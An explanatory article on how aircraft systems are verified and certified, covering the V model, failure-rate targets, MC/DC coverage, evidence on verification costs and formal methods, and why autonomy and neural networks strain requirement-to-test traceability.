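# Linear Verification and Autonomous Aircraft: Whether It Can Suffice and What Would Have to Replace It

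## How are aircraft systems verified today?

An airliner may not carry passengers until an aviation authority has found that its design meets the airworthiness rules. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Neither can inspect every wire and line of code, so the manufacturer assembles the evidence. Its engineers write down what each system must do, design and build the system to meet those requirements, test it against them, and give the authority a record that connects the steps. Commercial flying has become extremely safe under this arrangement.

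It is less clear that this arrangement will work for aircraft that make some of their own decisions. In June 2025, a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, pointed to the rising cost of checking complex aircraft. It concluded in *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) that "traditional linear verification methods are insufficient, and a new paradigm is needed".

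### The vocabulary

The task force notes that people in the industry often confuse the terms for this work. Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements, while validation shows that those requirements describe the system people need. An autopilot can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if nobody considered that a pilot might dial in a new altitude while the aircraft is already levelling off at the old one, the autopilot may satisfy every written requirement and still do something dangerous. Certification is an authority's finding that a system complies with the applicable rules. Assurance, the broadest of these terms, means both justified confidence that a system will do its intended job safely and the work that produces that confidence.

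Automation, autonomy and machine learning are also distinct, as a 2026 article in Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, explains. Automation carries out a defined task, such as holding a heading on autopilot. An autonomous system, such as an uncrewed aircraft that may pick its own diversion airport, has delegated authority to choose and act toward a goal within set bounds. Machine learning is a way of building a component by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing every rule. A camera system that only recognises runways and displays them to the pilot may use machine learning without having any authority, while an autonomous aircraft may run entirely on handwritten rules.

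### One requirement, down and up the V

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left arm by breaking the aircraft's functions into smaller pieces until they reach code and circuits. They then test the pieces, the assembled systems and finally the aircraft as they move up the right arm. Each test checks the description at the same height on the left arm.

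Suppose an autopilot is climbing and must level off at 10,000 feet, the altitude the pilot has selected. This manoeuvre is called altitude capture. The requirements and figures below are invented to keep the example short. Real requirements are much longer. *Flight Guidance System Requirements Specification* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2003) is a whole report on the mode logic of such a system, the rules by which it switches from one way of flying to another.

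The work starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which safety engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail, and judge the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. If altitude capture fails and a warning sounds, the crew can level off by hand, but if it fails silently, the aircraft keeps climbing into airspace where another aircraft may be flying. The engineers might class the silent failure as "hazardous", the second most severe category.

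Next come the system requirements. The autopilot shall level the aircraft within 100 feet of the selected altitude. It shall also compare two independent altitude sources and alert the crew if they disagree, a requirement that exists only because of the hazard. Software engineers turn the levelling requirement into something a programmer can implement: the software shall enter capture mode if the pilot has armed capture and the aircraft is either within 200 feet of the selected altitude or, at its present vertical speed, less than ten seconds from reaching it. The code is then almost a transcription:

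`if armed and (near or closing) then capture`

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, an overview from NASA's Langley Research Center, notes that the usual guidelines for aircraft software forbid recursion and allocating new memory while a program runs. These restrictions let engineers put firm bounds on the resources the program will use.

On the way back up, a unit test exercises this fragment by itself. The tester sets the distance to the selected altitude just below 200 feet, at 200 feet and just above it, because mistakes are often found at limits. An integration test runs the software on the flight computer, which receives altitude data and sends commands to the controls. Engineers can feed in a false altitude to see whether the alert appears. Finally, a test pilot flies the climb at different weights and speeds. This flight test checks the system requirement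 and gives engineers a late chance to discover that the requirement was wrong.

Traceability links the stages of the V. An engineer can trace any line of code to the software requirement behind it, then to the system requirement, and then to the function or the hazard, and can follow the same links in the other direction to the tests. Goodloe states the underlying logic compactly. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ the required result. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S ends in a state where φ holds. For altitude capture, ψ might be "capture armed, aircraft climbing, altitude data valid" and φ "level within 100 feet of the selected altitude". Anyone who can write φ down can also work out what counts as a failure, and so can write a test for it.

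### The standards

Four industry documents each cover part of this work. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), usually called ARP4754B, covers capturing and validating requirements for the aircraft and its systems, and verifying that the finished design meets them. ARP4761A covers safety assessment, including the hazard analysis and the probability calculations. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware, such as the chips in the flight computer. In the altitude example, ARP4761A guides the hazard assessment, ARP4754B guides the system requirements and the flight test, and DO-178C guides the work from the software requirement through the code to the software tests.

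The four documents are guidance, not law. The legal rule for the systems of large American airliners is a short regulation, section 25.1309. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes acceptable ways to comply with it, including the industry documents, but manufacturers may propose others. DO-178C also allows more than one procedure. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* explains that DO-178C provides objectives for each stage of the software's life, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied. EASA's corresponding text is nearly the same.

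Military aircraft and spacecraft follow related documents with different tolerances for risk. The AIAA task force observes that a military operator may accept losing an uncrewed aircraft if the mission succeeds, which civil rules do not allow an airline to do.

### How safe, and how much rigour

The standards require more work for systems whose failure would be worse. The FAA sorts "failure conditions" (states of the aircraft caused by failures or errors) into five classes and sets a ceiling on how often each may occur. The class determines the development assurance level (DAL), from A to E. The table gives the ceilings as average probabilities per flight hour, along with the corresponding software level and kind of structural coverage (explained below).

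| Failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Level | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A | MC/DC, decision and statement |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | Decision and statement |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Statement |
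| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D | None |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | None |

The figure of one in a billion has a rougher origin than it appears to. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a goal of less than one systems-caused accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check that total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

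10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the ceiling, would suffer a systems-caused catastrophe about once in ten million hours. An aircraft with three hundred would miss the original British goal without exceeding the ceiling for any one condition. The FAA keeps the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed under it have done well in service. It also warns that a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

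### Failure rates for hardware, process evidence for software

For physical parts the arithmetic is straightforward. Suppose each of the autopilot's two altitude sources goes wrong about once in 10,000 hours. If one goes wrong, the two disagree and the crew hears an alert, so a silent failure needs both to go wrong together. Over a one-hour flight the chance of that is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

a tenth of the ceiling for a hazardous condition. Engineers draw such combinations as a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure condition to the faults that could cause it. The multiplication is valid only if the sources fail independently. A shared power supply would spoil it, as would ice that affects both sensors, and a good part of safety assessment consists of hunting for such common causes. Where the manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA counts the whole set as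 one.

This calculation does not work for software, because a program does not wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it fails again whenever the same inputs and internal state recur. Two computers running the same faulty capture logic will miss the altitude at the same moment, so a second copy gives no protection against the error. Engineers could estimate how often flights produce the triggering situation only if they knew what it was, and in that case they would fix the bug. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing such software, the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

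Manufacturers verify complex or highly connected aircraft systems through development assurance, the accepted substitute for testing everything. It is a planned set of activities meant to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation before the aircraft flies. The FAA says that manufacturers used to test roughly everything, and that this can still work for simple systems with few functions. For complex or highly connected systems, it is either impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Aerospace America describes the result as two "ledgers", one of failure rates for parts that break and one of process evidence for software.

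A complex chip falls into both categories, since it can contain design errors as well as wear out. DO-254 therefore covers its design as DO-178C covers software, while its random failures still go into the fault tree.

DO-178C sets more objectives for more critical software. Rapita Systems counts 71 for level A, 69 for level B and 62 for level C. The 10⁻⁹ that tables of this kind often print next to level A is a rate for the failure condition, though it can be misread as one for the software. DO-178C provides no way to derive a probability from completing the 71 objectives. The industry trusts level A software because the process is strict and because software built this way has a good record.

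### Structural coverage and MC/DC

If testing cannot be exhaustive, engineers need a way to decide when they have tested enough. Testing every requirement is part of the answer. But tests drawn from requirements may never run code that no requirement mentions, and such code could do something nobody intended. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) point out this gap in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide written by people from NASA, the FAA and industry.

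Structural coverage closes part of the gap. Engineers run the tests they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code those tests exercised. If some code was not exercised, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Engineers may not write a test from the code itself just to cover it, because they would then tend to assume that whatever the code does is correct.

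The measures in the table differ in how much they require, as the capture rule illustrates. Its three conditions are A (capture is armed), B (the aircraft is near the altitude) and C (it is approaching that altitude fast), and the rule is "A and (B or C)".

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. A single test with all three conditions true will run the capture command, and it would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" where "and" belongs. Decision coverage, which level B adds, requires the whole expression to be true at least once and false at least once. Two tests can do that: one armed and near, the other near but not armed, with the aircraft not closing fast in either. Both would pass even if the programmer had left out condition C.

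Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Here the tests must show that each condition, by itself, can change the outcome. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: armed | B: near | C: closing | Capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | no |
| 2 | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | false | false | true | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in B, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate C in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate A. Running every combination would take eight tests.

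The saving in tests is small here but grows quickly. For n independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while exhaustive testing needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of just over 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five avionics units from 1995. About four in five had a single condition, for which MC/DC saves no tests, but two had 36 conditions or more. With 36 independent conditions, exhaustive testing at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years, while a minimum MC/DC set of 37 tests would take under half a second. Finding the right 37 is the hard part. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

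Testing so few combinations can also miss errors. If the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both", all four tests above would still pass. The error would show only when the aircraft is both near the altitude and closing fast, for example when the pilot selects an altitude just above a rapidly climbing aircraft. No four-test MC/DC set for this rule includes that case, though a careful tester working from the requirement would probably try it anyway. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a handbook page that uses a rule of the same form, recommends either the full set of combinations or the MC/DC minimum. NASA's standards require at least the minimum for safety-critical software unless the project obtains a waiver.

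Coverage is thus a check on the tests, and its usefulness depends on how much of the software's decision-making is visible in the structure of the code. In ordinary avionics software, decisions are written as explicit branches, like the capture rule. A neural network has hardly any such branches, so tests can cover all of its code and still show little about its behaviour.

### What "linear" means

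When the AIAA task force objects to linear verification, it does not define "linear". The natural reading is a fixed sequence, from requirements to design, code and tests, that ends in one approval. The word does not refer to linear equations or the mathematics of control systems.

On that reading, it is fair to object that nobody develops an aircraft in a single pass and that the standards do not expect it. SAE International's *Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, which works through the design of a wheel brake system, presents the steps in order but cautions that in real programmes the aircraft, its systems and their parts often develop at the same time. Hayhurst and colleagues describe software verification as part of every stage of development, because testing at the end cannot build in quality. The task force says that designer, operator and authority reach airworthiness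 by repeatedly exchanging information. If "linear" meant "without going back", the criticism would apply to a method that hardly anyone uses.

Returning to an earlier step does not change how the steps of linear verification depend on each other, though. A bad flight test may force engineers to rewrite the altitude requirement. They then rework the software requirement, the code and the tests below it, until the record again links the hazard to the flight test without gaps. However many times they repeat this, nobody can judge a test until someone has written down what counts as passing.

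After approving a new kind of system, the FAA lets the manufacturer keep collecting data in service, but only to relax precautions, such as frequent checks, that were built in while data were scarce. For any change to the design, the manufacturer must at least assess whether the existing safety assessment and development records still hold. If they do not, it must produce new evidence before the changed system can be approved.

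## Do high verification costs show that a new approach is needed?

The AIAA task force rejects linear verification in a short paragraph that is mostly about cost. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Aircraft costs and software complexity have grown exponentially, which makes development and verification "increasingly costly and unsustainable". Autonomy adds to the complexity.
2. Engineers have tried to verify designs earlier, and have invested in formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design or program has a stated property) and digital engineering (building the system first as linked computer models). Verification costs have not fallen substantially.
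3. This "suggests" that traditional linear methods are insufficient and that aerospace needs a new paradigm.

Verification costs have certainly risen, but there is much less evidence about savings. Even if both premises are true, they concern whether linear verification is affordable, not whether it can show that an autonomous aircraft is safe.

### Where the cost figures come from

*System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009), written for an industry programme that included Boeing and Airbus, estimated that the amount of code on board aircraft had doubled every four years since the mid-1990s. It projected 27 million lines for the 2010s at a cost of more than $10 billion, or roughly $370 a line. *AADL and Model-based Engineering* (Feiler, 2014) put the total system cost of the Boeing 777 at $12 billion and the later 787 at $24 billion. It gave software's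 share of system cost as 45% in 1997 and 66% in 2010, and forecast 88% for 2024. These figures do not show how much of the growth in cost came from verification.

The main source on the cost of verification itself is Guillaume Brat, who led a software engineering group at NASA's Ames Research Center. His *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* (2017) attributes 75% of the cost of developing aircraft software to verification and validation. He blames the cost mostly on DO-178B, the software standard of the time, which relied heavily on testing and demanded high MC/DC coverage. But his NASA slides, *Advanced Software V&V for Civil Aviation and Autonomy*, put verification and validation at only 40–50% of software cost.

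A pie chart on the same slide explains most of the difference. It divides a typical aviation budget into 50% for software verification and validation, 20% for the rest of software development and 30% for everything else. Verification and validation are therefore 50/70, or 71%, of the software cost. The 40–50% figure is probably a share of the total budget that Brat mislabelled as a share of software cost. He names no aircraft programme as the source of either figure, so both are rough estimates.

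The military figures are similar in kind. In *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (2009), Walter Storm of Lockheed Martin put testing at over a third of system development cost, and a full test set-up at more than $20 a minute. He also forecast that an "emerging control system" for a single vehicle would raise development costs by about half and double the cost of verification and validation. That forecast supports the task force's view that newer kinds of control make the problem worse.

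Brat adds that 80–90% of faults enter between requirements and code, while testing catches 96% of them. His percentages match a chart in Feiler's slides:

| Stage | Faults introduced | Faults found | Relative cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, system design and software architecture | 70% | 3.5% | 1 |
| Component design, coding and unit test | 20% | 16% | 5 |
| Integration test | 10% | 50.5% | 20 |
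| System test | 0% | 9% | 80 |
| Acceptance test or later | – | 20.5% | 300–1,000 |

The first two rows account for 90% of the faults introduced, and the last four for 96% of those found. Feiler credits the chart to three works from 1981, 2002 and 2004, which all cover software in general. *System and Software Architecture Using AADL* (Feiler, 2010) contains an earlier version that cites the same three works but gives repair costs of 16 and 40 where the later version gives 20 and 80.

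Most of the promised saving depends on the multiplier for the faults found last, which is the least certain number in the chart. Suppose that every fault would cost the same to repair at the start. On the 2014 figures, the 20.5% of faults found last would then account for 77% of the repair bill if the multiplier is 300, and 92% if it is 1,000.

The five sources the task force cites for its claim about rising costs are not independent of one another. One, *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System* (Gross, 2016), is the master's thesis of the task force's leader, Kerianne Hobbs, who published as Gross at the time. Her cost figures come from Feiler, another of the five, although the task force cites a different Feiler work, from 2014, on safety assessment. Gross also co-wrote the third source, the Air Force Research Laboratory study *Test and Evaluation, Verification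 and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration* (Clark, Kearns and colleagues). She reports that the Defense Department then adopted her team's vision in the fourth, its *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015). The fifth is by Brat, whose fault percentages match Feiler's.

Costs could still be rising as fast as the task force believes, and few engineers would dispute that they are rising. But the fault figures do not show that linear verification fails to find faults. If the figures are right, testing catches nearly all the faults that anyone finds, but late and expensively. The figures leave out the faults that nobody found, which matter most for safety.

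### Have formal methods saved money?

The task force attaches all five citations to its sentence about rising costs and gives none for its statement that earlier verification, formal methods and digital engineering have failed to bring substantial savings. Brat's 2017 paper comes closest to the subject, since it reviews five years of NASA work meant to reduce these costs.

Its main trial used the Transport Class Model, a computer simulation of a mid-size, twin-engine airliner. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) describes the work in detail. The simulation came without written requirements, so the team started from 88 requirements based on American airworthiness rules. They then used Boeing 737 training manuals to help reduce these to 20 properties of the guidance system that they could try to prove.

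They then used a model checker, a program that searches for any way a design could violate a stated property. Theirs used k-induction. The tool first shows that the property holds for the first k steps after the system starts. It then tries to show that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step. If both parts succeed, the property always holds. The second part can fail even for a true property, because the tool may begin from a sequence of states that the real system could never reach.

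The team verified 17 of the 20 properties. Ten went through directly, and one needed a more limited form of model checking combined with testing. The other six defeated the tool even with a limit of five hours, until the team broke them into smaller claims about separate components. For example, one property required the guidance system to be able to climb at a set rate. The team split it into four claims:

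- The mode logic engages the flight-path controller when the pilot selects it and is not moving the stick.
- The mode logic leaves the altitude controller off when the pilot has not selected it.
- The altitude controller sends no flight-path command while it is off.
- The flight-path controller, when engaged, pitches the aircraft towards the commanded path.

Together, these claims imply that the software will issue the right command. To conclude that the aircraft will climb, the team also had to assume that the sensors were correct and that the control surfaces would carry out the commands. The other three of the 20 properties concerned functions that the simulation lacked, such as automatic spoilers.

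Just writing the requirements precisely exposed a conflict between two of them. One required the flight-path controller to engage whenever the pilot had selected it and was not moving the stick. The other required it to hand over to the altitude controller within 200 feet of the selected altitude. Both could not hold near that altitude, so the team had to rewrite the first.

The whole exercise took about three person-months. The team itemised 3.2, of which running the proofs took only 0.2 and finding requirements, translating them into formal terms and working out physical assumptions took 1.25. Nobody verified the same simulation by conventional testing, so the trial could not measure a saving. Brat writes that he and his colleagues "believe" that systematic use of their tools will reduce industry's costs, but reports no measured reduction.

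Industry provides better evidence. Cofer, Whalen and Miller describe how Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, used model checking on the software that manages cockpit displays in large airliners. Engineers wrote the software's requirements as 593 properties and checked them while the design was still changing, which let them find and correct 98 errors in early models. By the end, the product's own engineers, not only specialists, were running the checks after every design change. Cofer and his co-authors say that the early corrections reduced later testing costs, but not by how much.

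They also report a project, funded by the US Air Force, that directly compared testing with model checking on software for an uncrewed aircraft. The software compared three copies of each sensor reading and rejected faulty ones. A separate team used each method, and both worked from the same requirements. The model-checking team found twelve errors in a third less time than the testing team, which found none. The largest part of the software had about 6 × 10¹³ reachable states, so visiting each one once, at a hundred a second, would take about 19,000 years.

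The count of twelve errors to none overstates model checking's advantage over testing. Storm explains that the testing was not comprehensive, that three of the twelve errors concerned requirements the demonstration system did not implement, and that one was redundant. He judged that full testing would probably have found three of the others. None of the twelve belonged to the severity classes that affect safety of flight. The time comparison, however, is biased against model checking, because its hours included diagnosing and fixing errors in the software design, while the testing hours covered only writing, running and correcting the tests.

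The evidence for digital engineering is mostly a forecast. The industry programme that Feiler and colleagues describe spent two months building and analysing a shared model of an aircraft, to which suppliers added models of their own parts. Engineers could then detect mismatches, such as two suppliers using different units, before anyone built anything. The participants judged the concept sound and expected the savings to exceed the cost of the extra modelling, but they had not yet tried it on a full aircraft programme.

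Formal methods have found errors early in real avionics, and in one small comparison they took less effort than testing. This evidence does not establish that they reduce the cost of a whole aircraft, but it counts against the view that industry has tried them and found them inadequate.

### Expensive is not the same as insufficient

If verification costs have not fallen, the shape of the linear sequence may be the reason, but so may growth in the amount of software. If the amount of code doubles every four years, the cost of verifying each line must fall by about 16% a year to keep the total constant. Even if better tools cut the cost per line by an impressive 10% a year, the total would still rise by about 7% a year, which could hide the savings.

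Slow adoption is another likely reason. Brat wrote in 2017 that industry used none of the many existing languages for formal requirements, because engineers found them either too mathematical or not expressive enough. Cofer and colleagues list other obstacles: the cost of building separate models for analysis, the difficulty of keeping them consistent with the design, and tools too weak for industrial problems. They thought newer design software was removing most of these obstacles. But where engineers still write requirements in ordinary prose, someone must translate them before a model checker can check them.

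A proof also saves little if the manufacturer must run all the same tests anyway. DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allow manufacturers to claim credit for proofs towards certification. This change within the existing process may remove some of the duplication without requiring a new paradigm.

Calling linear verification "insufficient" can mean that it costs too much or that it cannot provide adequate evidence of safety even with unlimited money. Cost data bear only on the first meaning. A manufacturer might spend heavily on verifying an ordinary flight computer and get excellent evidence, or test a badly specified autonomous system cheaply and learn very little.

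The one good argument linking cost to safety is that people may skip verification they cannot afford, so a method that works in principle may fail in practice. The Department of Defense argues that the rising cost of testing leads decision-makers to accept more risk. It also quotes the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, which found that the autonomy technologies then in service had bypassed formal testing because of urgent wartime needs. Skipped verification is a serious concern for military aircraft because their operators tolerate more risk. If a civil manufacturer cannot afford the verification, the aircraft will probably never enter service.

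The Defense Department's strategy calls existing methods "by themselves, insufficient" for autonomous systems, chiefly because such systems have too many possible states and must work in environments that nobody can fully predict. Those reasons would hold even if testing were nearly free, and they support the task force's conclusion much better than the price of verification does.

The strategy's remedy is also less radical than the phrase "new paradigm" suggests. The department wanted to add evidence throughout the V, monitor systems in operation and combine the results in a structured argument. It kept the traditional tests at the end as a final check on all the evidence. Clark and colleagues likewise asked how to "supplement" traditional testing. Ten years after the strategy, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) presents runtime assurance, continuous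 testing and adversarial testing as methods within developmental testing.

### What generative AI changes

The task force's paper excludes the use of generative AI to write software, documents and test cases. A year later, an AIAA working group argued in Aerospace America that this use was the most consequential recent change in how the industry builds and scales aerospace autonomy. Engineers can now produce code, tests and documents faster than they can justify confidence in them.

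The working group gives no measurements, but Brat's pie chart allows a rough calculation. Of every 70 dollars spent on software, 20 go to development and 50 to verification and validation. If AI made development free and changed nothing else, software costs would fall by 29%, and the share spent on verification and validation would rise from 71% to 100%, even though neither had become less efficient. This is one reason not to read too much into a high share. If cheap code then encouraged manufacturers to put more of it on each aircraft, the total cost of verification would also grow.

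AI can also write the tests. But if one model misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass because the tests contain the same mistake. Someone still has to check the tests against the requirement.

Formal proof is more promising because a computer can check the proof, so engineers do not have to read it or trust the AI that wrote it. The same applies if an AI breaks a difficult property into smaller claims, as the NASA team did by hand. If the claims are false or do not together imply the original property, the proof will fail, so the AI's mistake does no harm.

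These steps were a small part of the work in the NASA trial, however. The proofs and the decomposition took 0.45 of the 3.2 person-months, so eliminating both would have saved 14% of the effort. Preparing the models and tools took another 1.0 person-months, and using AI for that could have saved considerably more. The largest item was the 1.25 person-months spent on requirements and physical assumptions. AI could draft these too, but no proof checker can determine whether a formal requirement matches what the engineers meant. In 2017, Brat hoped that software would learn to translate English requirements into formal ones, but he doubted that this would be the full answer, because requirements are ambiguous by nature.

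The earlier example of a pilot who selects a new altitude during altitude capture shows how such a translation could go wrong. Suppose an AI model formalises "level off within 100 feet of the selected altitude" and takes "selected" to mean the altitude on the dial when capture began. It could then write code that meets this formal requirement, and prove that it does, but the aircraft would level off at the old altitude. To prevent this, somebody who understands how pilots use the autopilot would have to read the formal requirement and notice the mistake.

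## Where does the chain from requirement to test break?

The stronger argument against linear verification is that each step provides evidence only if the earlier steps have succeeded. The AIAA task force also makes this argument, though not in its paragraph on cost. Autonomy breaks the first link, the requirements, because it removes the pilot who handled whatever they left out. Machine learning breaks later links, and an aircraft can have either problem without the other.

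### Requirements that the pilot used to complete

In the altitude example, a failure with a warning was less serious than a silent one because the crew could level off by hand. Engineers could end the requirement at the alert because the crew would decide what to do next. Without a pilot, engineers must also specify which altitude source the aircraft should trust, and what it should do if it can trust neither. Every other requirement that ends in an alert must likewise specify how the aircraft should respond.

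The AIAA task force observes that today's aircraft rely largely on people to handle complex failures and events nobody planned for. After an accident, the industry trains pilots differently or adds requirements to the design. Requirements were therefore never complete, even for piloted aircraft. Pilots covered many of the gaps and accidents exposed others, but an autonomous aircraft has to cope with the gaps by itself.

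*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) points out that we expect human decision-makers to take a "reasonable" course of action, which is very hard to express as a set of requirements. Suppose an engine fails just after take-off and the aircraft cannot glide back to the runway. A pilot looks at the fields and roads ahead, the wind and the people on the ground, and chooses where to land. An engineer could write a rule for choosing between an empty field and a busy road, but that rule may not cover a wet field and a quiet road. If an autonomous aircraft picks the wet field in a simulation, the tester cannot tell whether it passed, because nobody has written the requirement, which Goodloe calls φ.

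A very general requirement can cover every situation, including those nobody imagined, but to test it directly, engineers would have to operate an unverified system for a very long time. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one car accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers therefore break such a requirement down into requirements for sensors, controls and decisions, which no longer cover the unimagined situations. They can write prohibitions, such as a minimum distance from terrain, without listing every situation, but in an emergency there may be no option that respects all of them. Leahy and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on how to specify reasonable behaviour when the desired behaviour is no longer possible.

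None of this depends on machine learning. Leahy and colleagues wrote for a robotics working group of the IEEE, an engineering society, and deliberately left artificial intelligence aside as a largely separate issue. A planner made entirely of handwritten rules can have fully traceable code and still have incomplete requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, likewise distinguishes challenges caused by an unpredictable environment from those caused by how engineers build the system. In one of its case studies, engineers had formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm designed to grasp debris in space. Experiments on a physical test rig revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

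The best reply is to narrow the task. Engineers can predict what a factory robot will do because they control its surroundings. They can limit an aircraft's surroundings, though less completely, by defining its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. A cargo aircraft that flies one route in good weather needs far fewer requirements than one that may go anywhere. But weather can change in flight, so the engineers must still specify what the aircraft does outside the domain. This is manageable where one response is safe almost everywhere. In another of the workshop's cases, a drone that inspects mines retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal, but an aircraft with a failing engine over the ocean has no comparably simple safe response.

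### Traceability stops at the weights

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic. Each unit, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the individual weights during training by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers.

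Traceability breaks at the neural network's weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to match the values of the weights to particular functions. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies and adds, but that code would be the same whether the network recognised runways or recommended cruise altitudes, because the difference is in the weights.

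The loss matters most when something changes. If engineers revise the 200-foot limit in the handwritten capture rule, they can see which line to edit and which tests to repeat. To revise one behaviour of a network, they usually retrain it. Retraining may alter every weight and unintentionally change other behaviours, so earlier test results provide little evidence about the retrained network.

The industry has examined the mismatch formally. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, set up a joint committee, known as G-34 on the American side and WG-114 on the European. In 2021 it published a review of the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware. The review has two numbers and two titles: AIR6988 is SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and ER-022 is EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence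 in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE describes it as a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee later summarised the main gaps in a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025):

| Conventional development | Development of a learned component |
|---|---|
| Engineers work from knowledge, which they express as requirements and models | Engineers work from data |
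| People design software and hardware that other people can understand and audit | People cannot directly understand the complex design of the model |
| Engineers can trace source code to functional requirements | A machine develops the low-level design, which engineers cannot trace directly to functional needs |

The review also warned that gaps in the training data may cause the component to behave in ways nobody intended, and that conventional methods are poor at predicting or finding such behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the review concluded traditional methods are "not sufficient on their own", which leaves room for keeping them and adding to them. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* also found that existing practices do not address the data-driven part of machine learning.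 The committee's proposed remedy, a new standard called ED-324 or ARP6983, was still under development when EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) appeared.

A gap analysis compares documents with a technology. It can show that a manufacturer following DO-178C could not produce some of the expected evidence, but it does not measure how often learned components fail.

### Full coverage and a missed fault

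Structural coverage reveals little about a network, because a network runs the same arithmetic on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen test input covered 100% of the code.

Researchers have therefore proposed measuring coverage of the neurons instead. The simplest version counts a neuron as covered once some test has switched it on, meaning that its output is above zero. A three-neuron network shows how little this can reveal:

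f(x) = 1000·max(0, x − 0.500) − 2000·max(0, x − 0.501) + 1000·max(0, x − 0.502)

The expression max(0, …) replaces negative values with zero. Let x be the aircraft's altitude, scaled so that 0 is sea level and 1 is 10,000 feet. Let f be a correction to the aircraft's pitch that should be zero at every altitude. The table gives each neuron's contribution to f.

| x | Altitude (feet) | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | f(x) |
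|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.501 | 5,010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 0.502 | 5,020 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | −998 | 498 | 0 |

A tester who tries sea level and 10,000 feet will see every neuron both off and on and get the correct answer both times. If the programmer wrote each max as a separate "if", these two tests even achieve MC/DC, the strictest measure in DO-178C, because each decision has only one condition. But neither test catches the correction rising to 1 and falling back to 0 between 5,000 and 5,020 feet. A test at a random altitude has a 0.2% chance of landing in that band, and there is an 82% chance that a hundred such tests would all miss it.

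When tests fail to reach some ordinary code, engineers can ask whether that code should be there. In this network, they can't single out a neuron to remove, because the fault lies in how the three neurons combine. All three are needed to keep the output at zero at higher altitudes, and deleting the third would change the correction at 10,000 feet from 0 to −498.

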